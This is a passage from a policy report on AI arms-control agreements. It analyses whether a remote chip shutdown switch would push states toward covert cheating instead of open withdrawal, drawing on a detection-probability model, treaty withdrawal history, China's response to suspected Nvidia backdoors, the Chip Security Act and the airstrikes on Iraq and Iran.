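No single value of *d* fits all of these cases. The ranges in the next table are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements. They assume that the agreement has working inspections, a chip register and monitored factories, and that intelligence agencies are also looking for cheating.

| Kind of preparation | Pace | Rough range for *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Building a secret chip factory | Many years | Above 0.9 |
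| Running a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | A year or more | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Altering thousands of inspected chips one by one | Months | 0.7 to 0.95 |
| Running a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Months to a year | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Keeping a few thousand old chips off the register | Done before joining | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Saving up a software flaw | Slow to find, fast to use | 0.05 to 0.3 |

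The ranges for the two smallest efforts are the least certain because they depend almost entirely on spies and informers. The range for altered chips could be too high if the tests are poor.

A government would choose the least detectable method that gave it enough computing. If it wanted to replace most of the country's chips, it would have to use a method near the top of the table, where *d* is above the tipping point of 0.6. At a *d* of 0.8, covert preparation in the basic example is worth 4, compared with 28 for open withdrawal, so the government would do better to withdraw openly. If it needed only enough computing for its armed forces or one forbidden training run, it might manage with a few thousand old chips. At a *d* of 0.2, covert preparation is worth 76, which is more than open withdrawal.

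The software flaw is the exception, because exploiting one has a low *d* and could free most of a country's chips at once. If chip controls were sound enough to make such a flaw very unlikely, a large economy could hardly prepare for a shutdown in secret, and covert preparation would be a worry mostly for smaller projects. With controls as weak as today's, it is a worry for almost any government that has good engineers.

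The government will also act on its own estimate of *d*, which may be wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten note that public information gives little indication of what intelligence agencies can find when they combine all their methods. If those agencies are better at detecting cheating than the government thinks, it may cheat and get caught when it would otherwise have given notice of withdrawal. The other parties could discourage this by showing how much they can detect, but doing so would also show a cheating government what to avoid.

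## Whether withdrawal clauses have given real warning

If a shutdown switch led states to cheat in secret instead of withdrawing openly, the other parties would lose the warning that open withdrawal gives them. How much they would lose depends on how useful such warnings have been. Security treaties offer few cases, but they include states that gave notice and kept the rules until the last day, as well as states that broke the rules for years before giving notice.

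### Why a state gives notice when it could cheat

Legal scholars mostly treated withdrawal clauses as boilerplate until Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted how often states used them. Between 1945 and 2004, states withdrew 1,547 times from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. These withdrawals involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties, or 3.5 per cent.

Helfer distinguishes exit, which is public and lawful, from breach, which states usually try to hide, and asks why a government would ever exit if it could cheat secretly and probably get away with it. One reason is that a state that follows the withdrawal procedure can't face the sanctions the treaty authorises, and its reputation for keeping its word may suffer little. Leaving can also be a way to bargain. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed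 both to change, and later rejoined.

The MIRI draft would remove much of the legal advantage of giving notice, since its harshest measures could also fall on a state that had followed the withdrawal procedure. A rival that refused to renew licences during the notice period would also be punishing a lawful act. In both cases, the consequences of giving notice would be more like those of being caught cheating.

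Helfer also argues that if leaving is too easy, states will quit whenever compliance is inconvenient, and the others will put less effort into a treaty they expect to collapse. Making exit too hard will keep some states from joining, and those that do join may turn to "widespread treaty violations" when compliance becomes unexpectedly costly. This last point, which Helfer made in 2005 about treaties in general, is close to the argument against a shutdown switch.

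Helfer argues for this conclusion without measuring it, and some of the article's own evidence points the other way. Under international law, members can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless they can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Several states have nonetheless openly left organisations whose treaties have no such clause. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. They all came back within a few years. But a state may gain a weapon by secretly leaving an arms treaty, whereas it gains almost nothing by leaving a health organisation in secret.

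The best-known study of notice periods, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), examined a random sample of 142 treaties. As Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months, so the MIRI draft's one-year notice period is ordinary. Negotiators tended to choose longer notice when each member would be tempted to cheat while the others complied, which describes an AI agreement well. Most of the treaties in the sample had only two parties, so the percentages may not hold for larger agreements.

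A long notice period should help because members can't suddenly abandon one another. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes this as one of two ways withdrawal clauses encourage states to join. The other is that each state knows it can leave. Arms control negotiators want both kinds of reassurance, and *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) discusses the conflict between them. The parties want disarmament to last, but legislatures may insist on a way to reverse it.

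Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that even lawful withdrawal harms a state's relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. Reactions vary a great deal from case to case. The question is whether a much harsher consequence, such as remote shutdown of a state's AI chips, would change how states leave.

### States that left openly

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It had the usual supreme-interests clause, which required six months' notice of withdrawal. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

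Russia had known that the withdrawal was coming long before the formal notice. Bush had campaigned on missile defence and said in a speech on 1 May 2001 that the United States needed to move beyond the treaty. In October the Pentagon postponed several tests because they might have broken it. Before the treaty ended, the two governments negotiated and signed an agreement to cut deployed nuclear warheads. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended.

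Most of the warning that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty came from American politics rather than the withdrawal clause. The formal notice added a firm date and kept the United States bound for six more months. Russia objected but could not disable anything the United States wanted to keep. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force.

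The departures from the 1997 landmine convention look similar. The convention bans anti-personnel mines and, as Helfer notes, requires a state that leaves to explain its reasons in full. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, because of the threat from Russia. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments then debated withdrawal in public.

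The Baltic states filed their notices on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each notice took effect after six months. Press reports gave at least nine months' warning before the first of these countries could lawfully acquire a mine.

Secrecy would have gained them very little. Russia had never joined the convention, so it could use mines whatever they did. They also wanted to deter Russia, which meant letting it know that an invading army might meet minefields. Humanitarian organisations criticised them strongly, but no other member could take away their means of defence.

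Leaving the same convention was harder for Ukraine, because a withdrawal can't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations instead, although the convention doesn't provide for suspension. Helfer's argument predicts roughly this when a treaty blocks lawful exit, but Ukraine announced what it was doing. Helfer calls an open violation of this kind a "noisy" breach and expects it to hurt a state more than lawful exit, since it can bring sanctions. Ukraine could probably count on a good deal of sympathy, which a country breaking an AI agreement could not.

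### States that broke the rules first

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT only after inspectors had become suspicious. In 1992 they found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The IAEA then authorised a special inspection beyond the sites North Korea had declared. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, North Korea's notice of March 1993 cited a military exercise it considered threatening and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors.

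The other parties benefited from that notice. North Korea took it back one day before it would have taken effect, and later negotiations produced the 1994 Agreed Framework, which froze its plutonium programme for nearly a decade. But the freeze did not cover uranium enrichment, which American officials say North Korea was working on for part of that time, according to the Arms Control Association.

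The second notice gave almost no warning. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and it expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it was leaving and, as Bunn and Timerbaev explain, argued that it had to give only one more day of the required three months' notice because it had already served the rest in 1993. An AI agreement could prevent this by stating that a state which takes back its notice must give the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

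The first sign of trouble came from inspectors in 1992 and from intelligence agencies in 2002, not from the treaty's withdrawal clause. The 1993 notice was useful because it gave everybody time to negotiate about a problem they already knew of.

Russia's breach of the INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the view that states cheat mainly because leaving is dangerous, since Russian leaders had discussed leaving quite openly. In October 2007 Vladimir Putin said Russia would find it difficult to stay in unless other countries accepted the same limits. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary at the time, wrote in a memoir that the Russians told him that year they wanted to leave the treaty, and that he replied they would be on their own.

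Russia built a missile that the treaty banned while remaining a party to it. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had probably begun covert development by the mid-2000s and flight tests in the late 2000s. The treaty let a party fire certain missiles over long distances from fixed test launchers. Russia tested the new missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at short range from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia has always denied that the missile broke the treaty.

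In July 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. If Russia had given notice of withdrawal at the end of 2007, the treaty would have ended by the middle of 2008, about six years before the accusation, and everyone would have known why. American intelligence knew earlier than the public did, but it had to piece together what it could have read in a notice.

Russia acted openly with another treaty the same year. In July 2007 it gave 150 days' notice that it would suspend its part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. So Russia did not always prefer secrecy, and its different choices for the two treaties need explaining.

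### Iran's public threats

Iran is the most important current case. Its politicians have talked publicly about leaving the NPT throughout the autumn of 2026. In September, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the parliament's Presiding Board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). By mid-November, an MP was calling withdrawal a serious national demand and questioning the treaty's usefulness after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

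On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports him as saying that parliament could pass one quickly once the leadership had decided. The other parties have therefore had two months of warning before the formal three-month notice period has begun.

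That warning is about Iran's intentions and gives much less information about what Iran could build. The IAEA has had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since the strikes of June 2025, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October. The agency has also reported Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). If Iran gave notice tomorrow, inspectors would have no access to the sites they most wanted to see during the three-month notice period. A notice period is far more useful when monitoring continues throughout it.

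Iran's case at least shows that some politicians will discuss leaving a treaty even when leaving might get their country bombed. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate, held when the results of the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for now. The threats may be partly bargaining, like the American departure from UNESCO. They also don't rule out secret work, which engineers can carry on while lawmakers debate the treaty in public.

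The attacks may have weakened both reasons for an open exit. Iran was still a member when it was attacked, so its government can reasonably doubt that membership protects it. It has also seen what its opponents are prepared to do about a nuclear programme they distrust. A government in that position might see less value in staying and be more afraid to give notice. In the three-option model, both changes make covert preparation relatively more attractive.

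### Whether the cost of leaving explains the secrecy

The next table lists what each government in the completed cases risked by leaving openly and what it could hope to gain by cheating in secret. The entries are judgments, because governments rarely explain why they cheated.

| Case | Risk of leaving openly | Gain from secrecy | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | Criticism, and a Russia free to build defences | Small, as Russia was far behind | Gave notice |
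| Five states, landmine convention | Criticism | None against Russia, a non-member | Gave notice |
| Russia, conventional forces treaty | Criticism | Small, as NATO forces were well below the limits | Suspended openly |
| North Korea, NPT | Sanctions, lost nuclear trade, perhaps attack | Foreign technology and time | Breached, then gave notice |
| Russia, INF Treaty | Blame, and new American missiles | The United States stayed bound | Breached and denied it |

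North Korea fits fairly well the argument that states cheat in secret when they fear punishment for leaving a treaty. It was poor and exposed, and it had good reason to fear what its enemies would do if it openly set out to build a bomb. But the Arms Control Association points out that North Korea also benefited, as a member, from information and technology from other countries, which may well have relied on its promises. A government that wanted those benefits would have had a motive to stay and cheat even if nobody had threatened to punish it for leaving.

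The INF case fits the argument poorly. The United States couldn't switch off Russia's missiles, and the treaty didn't require a departing party to surrender anything. The main thing Russia would have lost by leaving was American restraint. Helfer notes that a two-party treaty ends for both sides when one leaves, whereas a larger treaty normally stays in force for everyone else. Several former Soviet republics had inherited the INF Treaty, but its limits mattered mostly to Washington and Moscow, so cheating was the only way for Russia to have the missiles while the United States went without.

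Adding this motive to the three-option model takes one more quantity. Let *B* be the extra value of working chips, or forbidden missiles, while the other side is still holding back. Then

Covert preparation = (1 − *d*)(*V* + *B*) + *d*(*v* − *P*)

As before, *d* is the chance of detection, *P* the penalty for cheating, and *V* and *v* the value of being outside with and without working equipment. In a case like the INF Treaty, a state keeps its missiles whether it leaves openly or gets caught, so *v* equals *V*. Open withdrawal is worth *V*, and secrecy pays when

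(1 − *d*)*B* > *dP*

If cheating has an even chance of being detected, it is worthwhile whenever the advantage of keeping the other side bound is greater than the penalty. This is true even if nobody has threatened a state that leaves.

For AI chips the condition is stricter, because a state caught cheating could lose its computing. With the basic example's values (*V* = 100, *v* = 20, *P* = 40, *d* = 0.4) and no risk of shutdown after notice, covert preparation is worth 52 + 0.6*B* and open withdrawal is worth 100. The government would therefore prefer to cheat only if *B* exceeded 80. If the chance of detection fell to 20 per cent, that threshold would fall to 30. If a switch made shutdown after notice very likely, open withdrawal would be worth only 28, and the government would cheat even if *B* were zero.

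This history suggests that removing the switch would do less to prevent covert cheating than one might expect, though it doesn't rule out that the switch encourages some. If a government joined an agreement mainly to slow a rival, *B* could be very large, and the government might hide its exit even if leaving openly were perfectly safe. Being able to give notice safely would make the most difference to a government that just wanted its freedom back and didn't much care whether the others stayed bound, as in the ABM and landmine cases.

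### Whether some states would cheat on any terms

A harsher view is that some governments sign agreements intending to break them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this view of China. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat", knowing that American courts and institutions will make the United States comply. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else down helps it catch up.

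If they are right, the terms of exit hardly matter for China. It would cheat with or without a shutdown switch, so the other parties would get no warning either way. Those parties would do better to focus on detection, or to have no agreement, which is what Dodge and Hochberg recommend.

Their evidence is weaker than their confidence suggests. The Chinese conduct they cite is mostly in trade, where they say China takes the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. Their arms control precedents are German and Soviet. The two reasons they give are also nearly the same, since a country that is behind gains most when its rivals comply and it doesn't. That gain is the *B* of the INF case. It gives China a strong motive to cheat, but the motive depends on how far behind China is and how likely it is to get caught, and both can change.

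The German precedent supports the argument that states are more likely to cheat secretly when leaving a treaty openly is hard. The victors of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany and gave it no lawful way to drop the limits on its armed forces. Germany rearmed secretly through the 1920s and announced it in March 1935, once it felt strong enough. Critics of a shutdown switch fear the same sequence. Dodge and Hochberg add that the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better detection alone would not have helped.

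The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, is the best example of a withdrawal clause failing to give warning. It allows any party to leave on three months' notice and has never had inspectors. A state that left would have faced little more than embarrassment. The Soviet Union instead built up an enormous secret weapons programme at about the time the convention came into force, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992. The Soviet government presumably chose to cheat rather than leave because it expected not to get caught and didn't want the Americans to restart their own programme.

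Negotiations might give some hint of whether a state means to keep an AI agreement or cheat on it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to become more powerful loses something by accepting terms that make exit harder, because it may later want to leave or renegotiate. A rising state that meant to keep the agreement should therefore bargain hard over shutdown and notice, while one that meant to cheat would have less reason to care about the terms of lawful withdrawal. The hint is weak, since a government that planned to cheat could bargain hard for show and would have its own reasons to object to remote shutdown.

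### How far so few cases can be trusted

This history includes every open withdrawal but only the secret breaches that were discovered. The true share of states that chose secrecy is therefore higher than the known cases suggest, and nobody can say by how much. Helfer's count of withdrawals is also incomplete, because it leaves out notices that states took back before they came into effect, including North Korea's in 1993, the best example of notice leading to a bargain.

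The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate why some governments gave notice and others cheated. The governments that gave formal notice without cheating first were all democracies, with parliaments and newspapers that would have made a secret exit difficult, while those that cheated were not democracies. The same half a dozen examples can support explanations based on the political system, what a state would lose by leaving, or the value of keeping others bound. Russia's open suspension of the conventional forces treaty counts against a purely political explanation, and the Biological Weapons Convention counts against one based only on what a state would lose by leaving. No state in any of these cases faced a rival that could disable its equipment by declining to sign a licence.

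The type of government also affects how much a formal notice is worth. The American and European withdrawals were visible in speeches and parliamentary debates months before anyone filed a document, so the other parties would have had plenty of warning without a clause. A closed government may give no such signals, so its formal notice, if it can be persuaded to give one, might be the only warning anyone gets. Remote shutdown would therefore do the most damage if it deterred a closed government from giving notice.

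## How states respond when others can disable their equipment

Some governments have bought chips and fighter jets that they suspected a foreign power could disable, and other states have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran. These cases are the closest available evidence on whether a state that could shut down another's AI chips would do so, and whether the target would respond in secret or openly buy something else.

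### China and the suspected switch in Nvidia's chips

Nvidia made the H20, an AI chip weaker than its best ones, to comply with American rules on exports to China. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales to China, and within weeks Chinese officials were warning people against using the chip.

China's response began with a public warning. On 21 July, the Ministry of State Security posted on its WeChat account that manufacturers might control foreign chips and devices remotely through hidden "backdoors", and suggested using domestic chips for the most sensitive posts, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and provide proof. The regulator cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's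 tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Xinhua's report does not name the experts or give technical evidence.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company added that its chips shouldn't have kill switches either.

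The denial was probably true, since Ansari's survey found no working prototype of remote disablement even in 2026. But Nvidia had no good way to prove it, because a buyer can't check billions of transistors for hidden functions. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Nvidia had software that could show which country some of its newest chips were in, and that Nvidia stressed the software could not disable them. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas companies that rent out computing to install software that can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A suspicious official in Beijing might see little difference between tracking a chip and being able to shut it down.

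So China acted on a suspicion that was probably wrong but that nobody could disprove. This is a problem for proposals to make withdrawal safe by leaving a remote shutdown switch out of an agreement, because a government that runs its AI on a rival's chips may still fear a hidden switch regardless of the treaty's terms.

### How openly China replaced the chips

China could have put Nvidia through a formal security review. In 2023 the regulator that summoned Nvidia announced such a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The Nvidia summons was much milder. Geopolitechs notes that a summons isn't normally a penalty, and that the likely fine for a company was at most 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia.

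The authorities also gave less public instructions, which mattered more. By mid-August, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), they had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging the use of H20s, most strongly for government or national security work. That November, Reuters reported, also from unnamed sources, that regulators had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

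When the United States allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in January 2026, Beijing itself held back some of the imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved them selectively, sometimes requiring the buyer to also buy domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio. In June, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) described a five-year plan for a national network of data centres running on 80 per cent domestic technology.

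China had publicly stated its goal of depending less on the United States. Many of the orders to carry it out were secret, but they reached so many companies that foreign reporters had them within weeks, so the United States had plenty of warning. A secret data centre staffed by a few hundred vetted engineers would be unlikely to give as much warning.

By late 2026 China was still short of chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new American rules had further restricted China's access, Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays, and the government was pushing harder for self-reliance. Substitution had changed what China bought, but foreign computing still mattered.

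It is hard to say how much of this the suspected switch caused. China had had a simpler reason to want its own chips since 2022, when American export controls showed that its supply could stop. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that Beijing had already used those controls to justify large investments in domestic chip firms. American officials had also said publicly that the H20 wasn't an advanced chip and that selling it might hold back Huawei, which probably made it less attractive to China. The summons may also have been partly a move in trade talks.

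China's later purchases suggest that its officials took the danger of remote shutdown seriously only for some uses. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rules would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If Beijing had been convinced that Washington could and would switch these chips off, it probably would not have let its leading AI companies have any. It seems to have kept foreign chips out of government and security work first, and used them elsewhere as what Tang and Tran call a temporary bridge.

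A state in an AI agreement would probably do the same. Its armed forces would stop relying on controlled chips long before its online shops did, so the threat of a shutdown would weaken first for military uses, which rivals fear most.

### Open where it was lawful

China could openly replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's because no rule or promise to the United States forbade it. This report calls that hedging, not covert preparation. Under the MIRI draft, a state that made chips without the required security features would be in breach, so it would have a reason to hide that production.

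Where American law did block purchases, Chinese buyers were much less open. CSIS describes an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. It also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its models on a mixture of chips bought before the bans, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

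These were mostly companies evading customs officers, and it isn't clear how far the Chinese government directed them. Still, Chinese buyers of the same kind of hardware were fairly open when the purchase was legal and secretive when it was not. That suggests the rules about substitution matter at least as much as the switch. If an agreement let its members build chips that no foreigner could switch off, provided inspectors could count the chips and monitor their use, a government worried about a shutdown could lawfully reduce its exposure, and the other members could see it doing so.

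A shutdown switch that members could lawfully replace would lose its power over time. Tang and Tran argue that each condition or layer of monitoring added to export controls gives China another reason to rely on its own computing, and so may shorten the period of dependence that gives the United States its leverage. In an agreement meant to last decades, the switch might be useful only for the first several years.

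CSIS cites an older example, the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have put encryption keys accessible to the US government into consumer products. European and Asian firms responded by marketing alternatives that promised privacy and sovereignty. This was also open substitution, since the customers and companies involved had no reason to hide what they were doing.

### What the Chip Security Act provides on disabling chips

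China's regulator had pointed to calls for chip tracking from American lawmakers, who had put the idea into the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Early readers disagreed about whether the bill might lead to a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version under which the Commerce Department would have assessed whether chips also needed mechanisms to modify their functions, by slowing them down or through a kill switch. CSIS read the draft as avoiding any suggestion of mandatory kill switches. Given this disagreement among American specialists, Chinese officials had some excuse for assuming that the bill would lead to one.

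The wording has since become more explicit. In June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga (2026), proposed adding its text to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The text would still require some mechanism for detecting diverted chips, and would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it.

The text says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". The Secretary therefore wouldn't have to require a switch, but the clause doesn't forbid it. It also leaves the department's other export powers unchanged. The Secretary would reassess the mechanisms each year for several years and could require further ones. A future Secretary who wanted a switch could argue that the law allowed one, and opponents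 would reply that Congress had mentioned kill switches to discourage them.

The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, which makes sense for a law against smuggling. But if the law ever led to a shutdown switch, only chips abroad would have one, unlike under a treaty in which every member accepts the same exposure.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us's page on the act. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip measures to the defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The act will therefore probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not, and congressional leaders had not released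 the final text.

### Allies and the F-35

America's allies had a similar worry in early 2025, when rumours spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, an American fighter jet that many of them fly. The worry had some basis, because in March Washington had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. This showed that it would use a partner's dependence as pressure even during a war.

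The F-35 has no remote shutdown switch, according to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. But Kellerman quotes an article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in which a former US defence official describes a "kill chain" that the United States essentially controls. The F-35 needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence for mapping and targeting, all of which the United States can withhold. Withholding them is more like letting a licence expire than sending a shutdown command, though the aircraft would gradually become less useful instead of stopping on a known date.

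CSIS names Spain, Portugal and Switzerland as allies that walked back or reconsidered F-35 purchases, citing American control through embedded software, rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. It doesn't separate these reasons, so we can't tell how much the software mattered. Belgium and Denmark decided in the same year to buy more F-35s. They apparently thought the best available jet was worth some dependence on a supplier they had reason to doubt.

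None of these governments had much reason for secrecy. They argued about the aircraft in parliaments and newspapers, and they were free to buy another one. Finding an equally good replacement was harder. Europe has the same difficulty with chips. Kellerman notes that the EU committed €43 billion to help double its share of the world's chip manufacturing, from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, and is on course for only 11.7 per cent. Replacing equipment openly can take so long that whoever can disable it keeps most of their leverage for years after everybody has noticed the danger.

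### Airstrikes on Iraq and Iran

The governments that responded with secrecy or by shutting out inspectors had suffered much worse than a suspected kill switch. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but over the following decade it built a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

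Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the programme had about 400 scientists and technologists and $400 million before the attack, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Former colleagues have disputed much of Hamza's account, so his figures are better evidence that the programme grew than of how much it grew.

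The long war with Iran was also pushing Iraq towards a bomb, and Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme even without the strike. But the strike is probably why Iraq hid the programme, since Iraq had just seen what could happen to a large reactor that everyone knew about.

Iran has reacted more openly but no more cooperatively. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran accused some IAEA officials of paving the way for the attack, and on 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the agreement that autumn after UN sanctions returned. Inspectors did return to some sites that had not been bombed, such as the Bushehr nuclear power station.

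Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. It then lost the ability to check where that uranium was, and by October 2026 its inspectors had still not got back into the bombed enrichment sites. The military pressure has also continued. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (3 December 2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution mentions that President Trump wants Congress to continue funding the Iran war.

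Iran publicly refused to let inspectors see what they most needed to see, but it neither gave notice of withdrawal nor pretended to comply. This is better for the other parties than being deceived, because they know that something may be wrong. But they know little more about Iran's uranium than they would if Iran had hidden it.

The threats of airstrikes and remote shutdown give a government different reasons to keep inspectors out. An attacker has to know where a data centre is to bomb it, so inspectors' reports can help it find targets. A controlled chip stops when its licence expires, even if nobody else knows where it is. Keeping inspectors out would help the government keep computing only if it used the secrecy to break the chips' controls or bring in uncontrolled chips. Remote shutdown thus gives a government less reason to hide the hardware it already has, but more reason to hide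 attempts to get around the shutdown.

Unlike an airstrike, a shutdown can also be reversed with a new licence, perhaps after a week of talks. Iraq could not get its Osirak reactor back by negotiating after Israel bombed it. A permanent kill switch would be closer to the airstrike because it could not be reversed either. A shutdown also kills nobody and leaves no ruined building for a government to explain to its public.

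### Whether the holder would use the switch

The United States has often cut off technology to pressure other countries. Kellerman describes how in 2020 it stopped foreign factories that relied on American software and equipment from supplying Huawei, which seriously disrupted the company's chip supply. It has since tightened, loosened and again tightened its rules on chip sales to China. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States restricted China's remote use of chips in third countries. Alibaba warned that this could affect some of its plans for overseas data centres.

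These measures mostly denied China computing that it had hoped to buy or rent. Stopping chips that already run a country's hospitals and banks would be far more hostile, and expensive for the holder. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in a single quarter from sales of less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal. If Washington disabled chips that a customer had paid for, other foreign customers would look for another supplier. The threat therefore isn't very credible in an ordinary trade dispute.

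The threat of a remote shutdown is much more credible against a state that has announced it is leaving an AI agreement. The state able to shut down the chips would be trying to prevent what it joined the agreement to prevent, and a shutdown would be its gentlest effective tool. The decision is also easier to make because it can be reversed. A president who would hesitate for weeks over bombing a data centre might let a licence lapse the same day and offer to renew it if the other side returned to negotiations.

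The threat of retaliation could make shutdown less likely. Kellerman borrows Farrell and Newman's term "weaponized interdependence" for the power a country gets from controlling the hub of a network that others depend on. That power works best when the dependence runs in one direction. A small country whose chips depended on American and Chinese signatures would have little to threaten in return, so the basic example's 90 per cent chance of shutdown seems reasonable for it. If the United States and China could each shut down the other's chips, either would lose its own soon after doing so. An even chance might be a better guess for them, and at an even chance open withdrawal is already a better option than covert cheating in the basic example.

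The first use of a switch would probably raise every government's estimate of *s*. Before 1981 Iraq could treat an attack on its reactor as one risk among several, but afterwards it had to assume that another visible reactor would be attacked too. Similarly, if the members of an AI agreement shut down one leaver's chips, the next government considering withdrawal would put *s* close to 1. The shutdown might therefore bring the leaver back to negotiations but lead several other states to prepare in secret.

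### Leverage without a switch

If an agreement left out the remote shutdown switch, its members would still have other ways to stop each other's computing. The simplest is to own the data centre where it runs. Tang and Tran note that companies renting out computing already meter its use and can in principle cut off a customer in real time. A country that trains its models in rented data centres abroad can therefore lose access to them even if the chips have no shutdown circuit.

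China could replace every Nvidia chip it owns with home-made ones and still depend on foreigners to maintain the machines that make them. Scott agreed to attach the MATCH Act, among other measures, to the defence bill. Faisal explains that the act would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted chip-making machines in China. A factory that lost its maintenance engineers would keep working for a while, but then its output would presumably fall.

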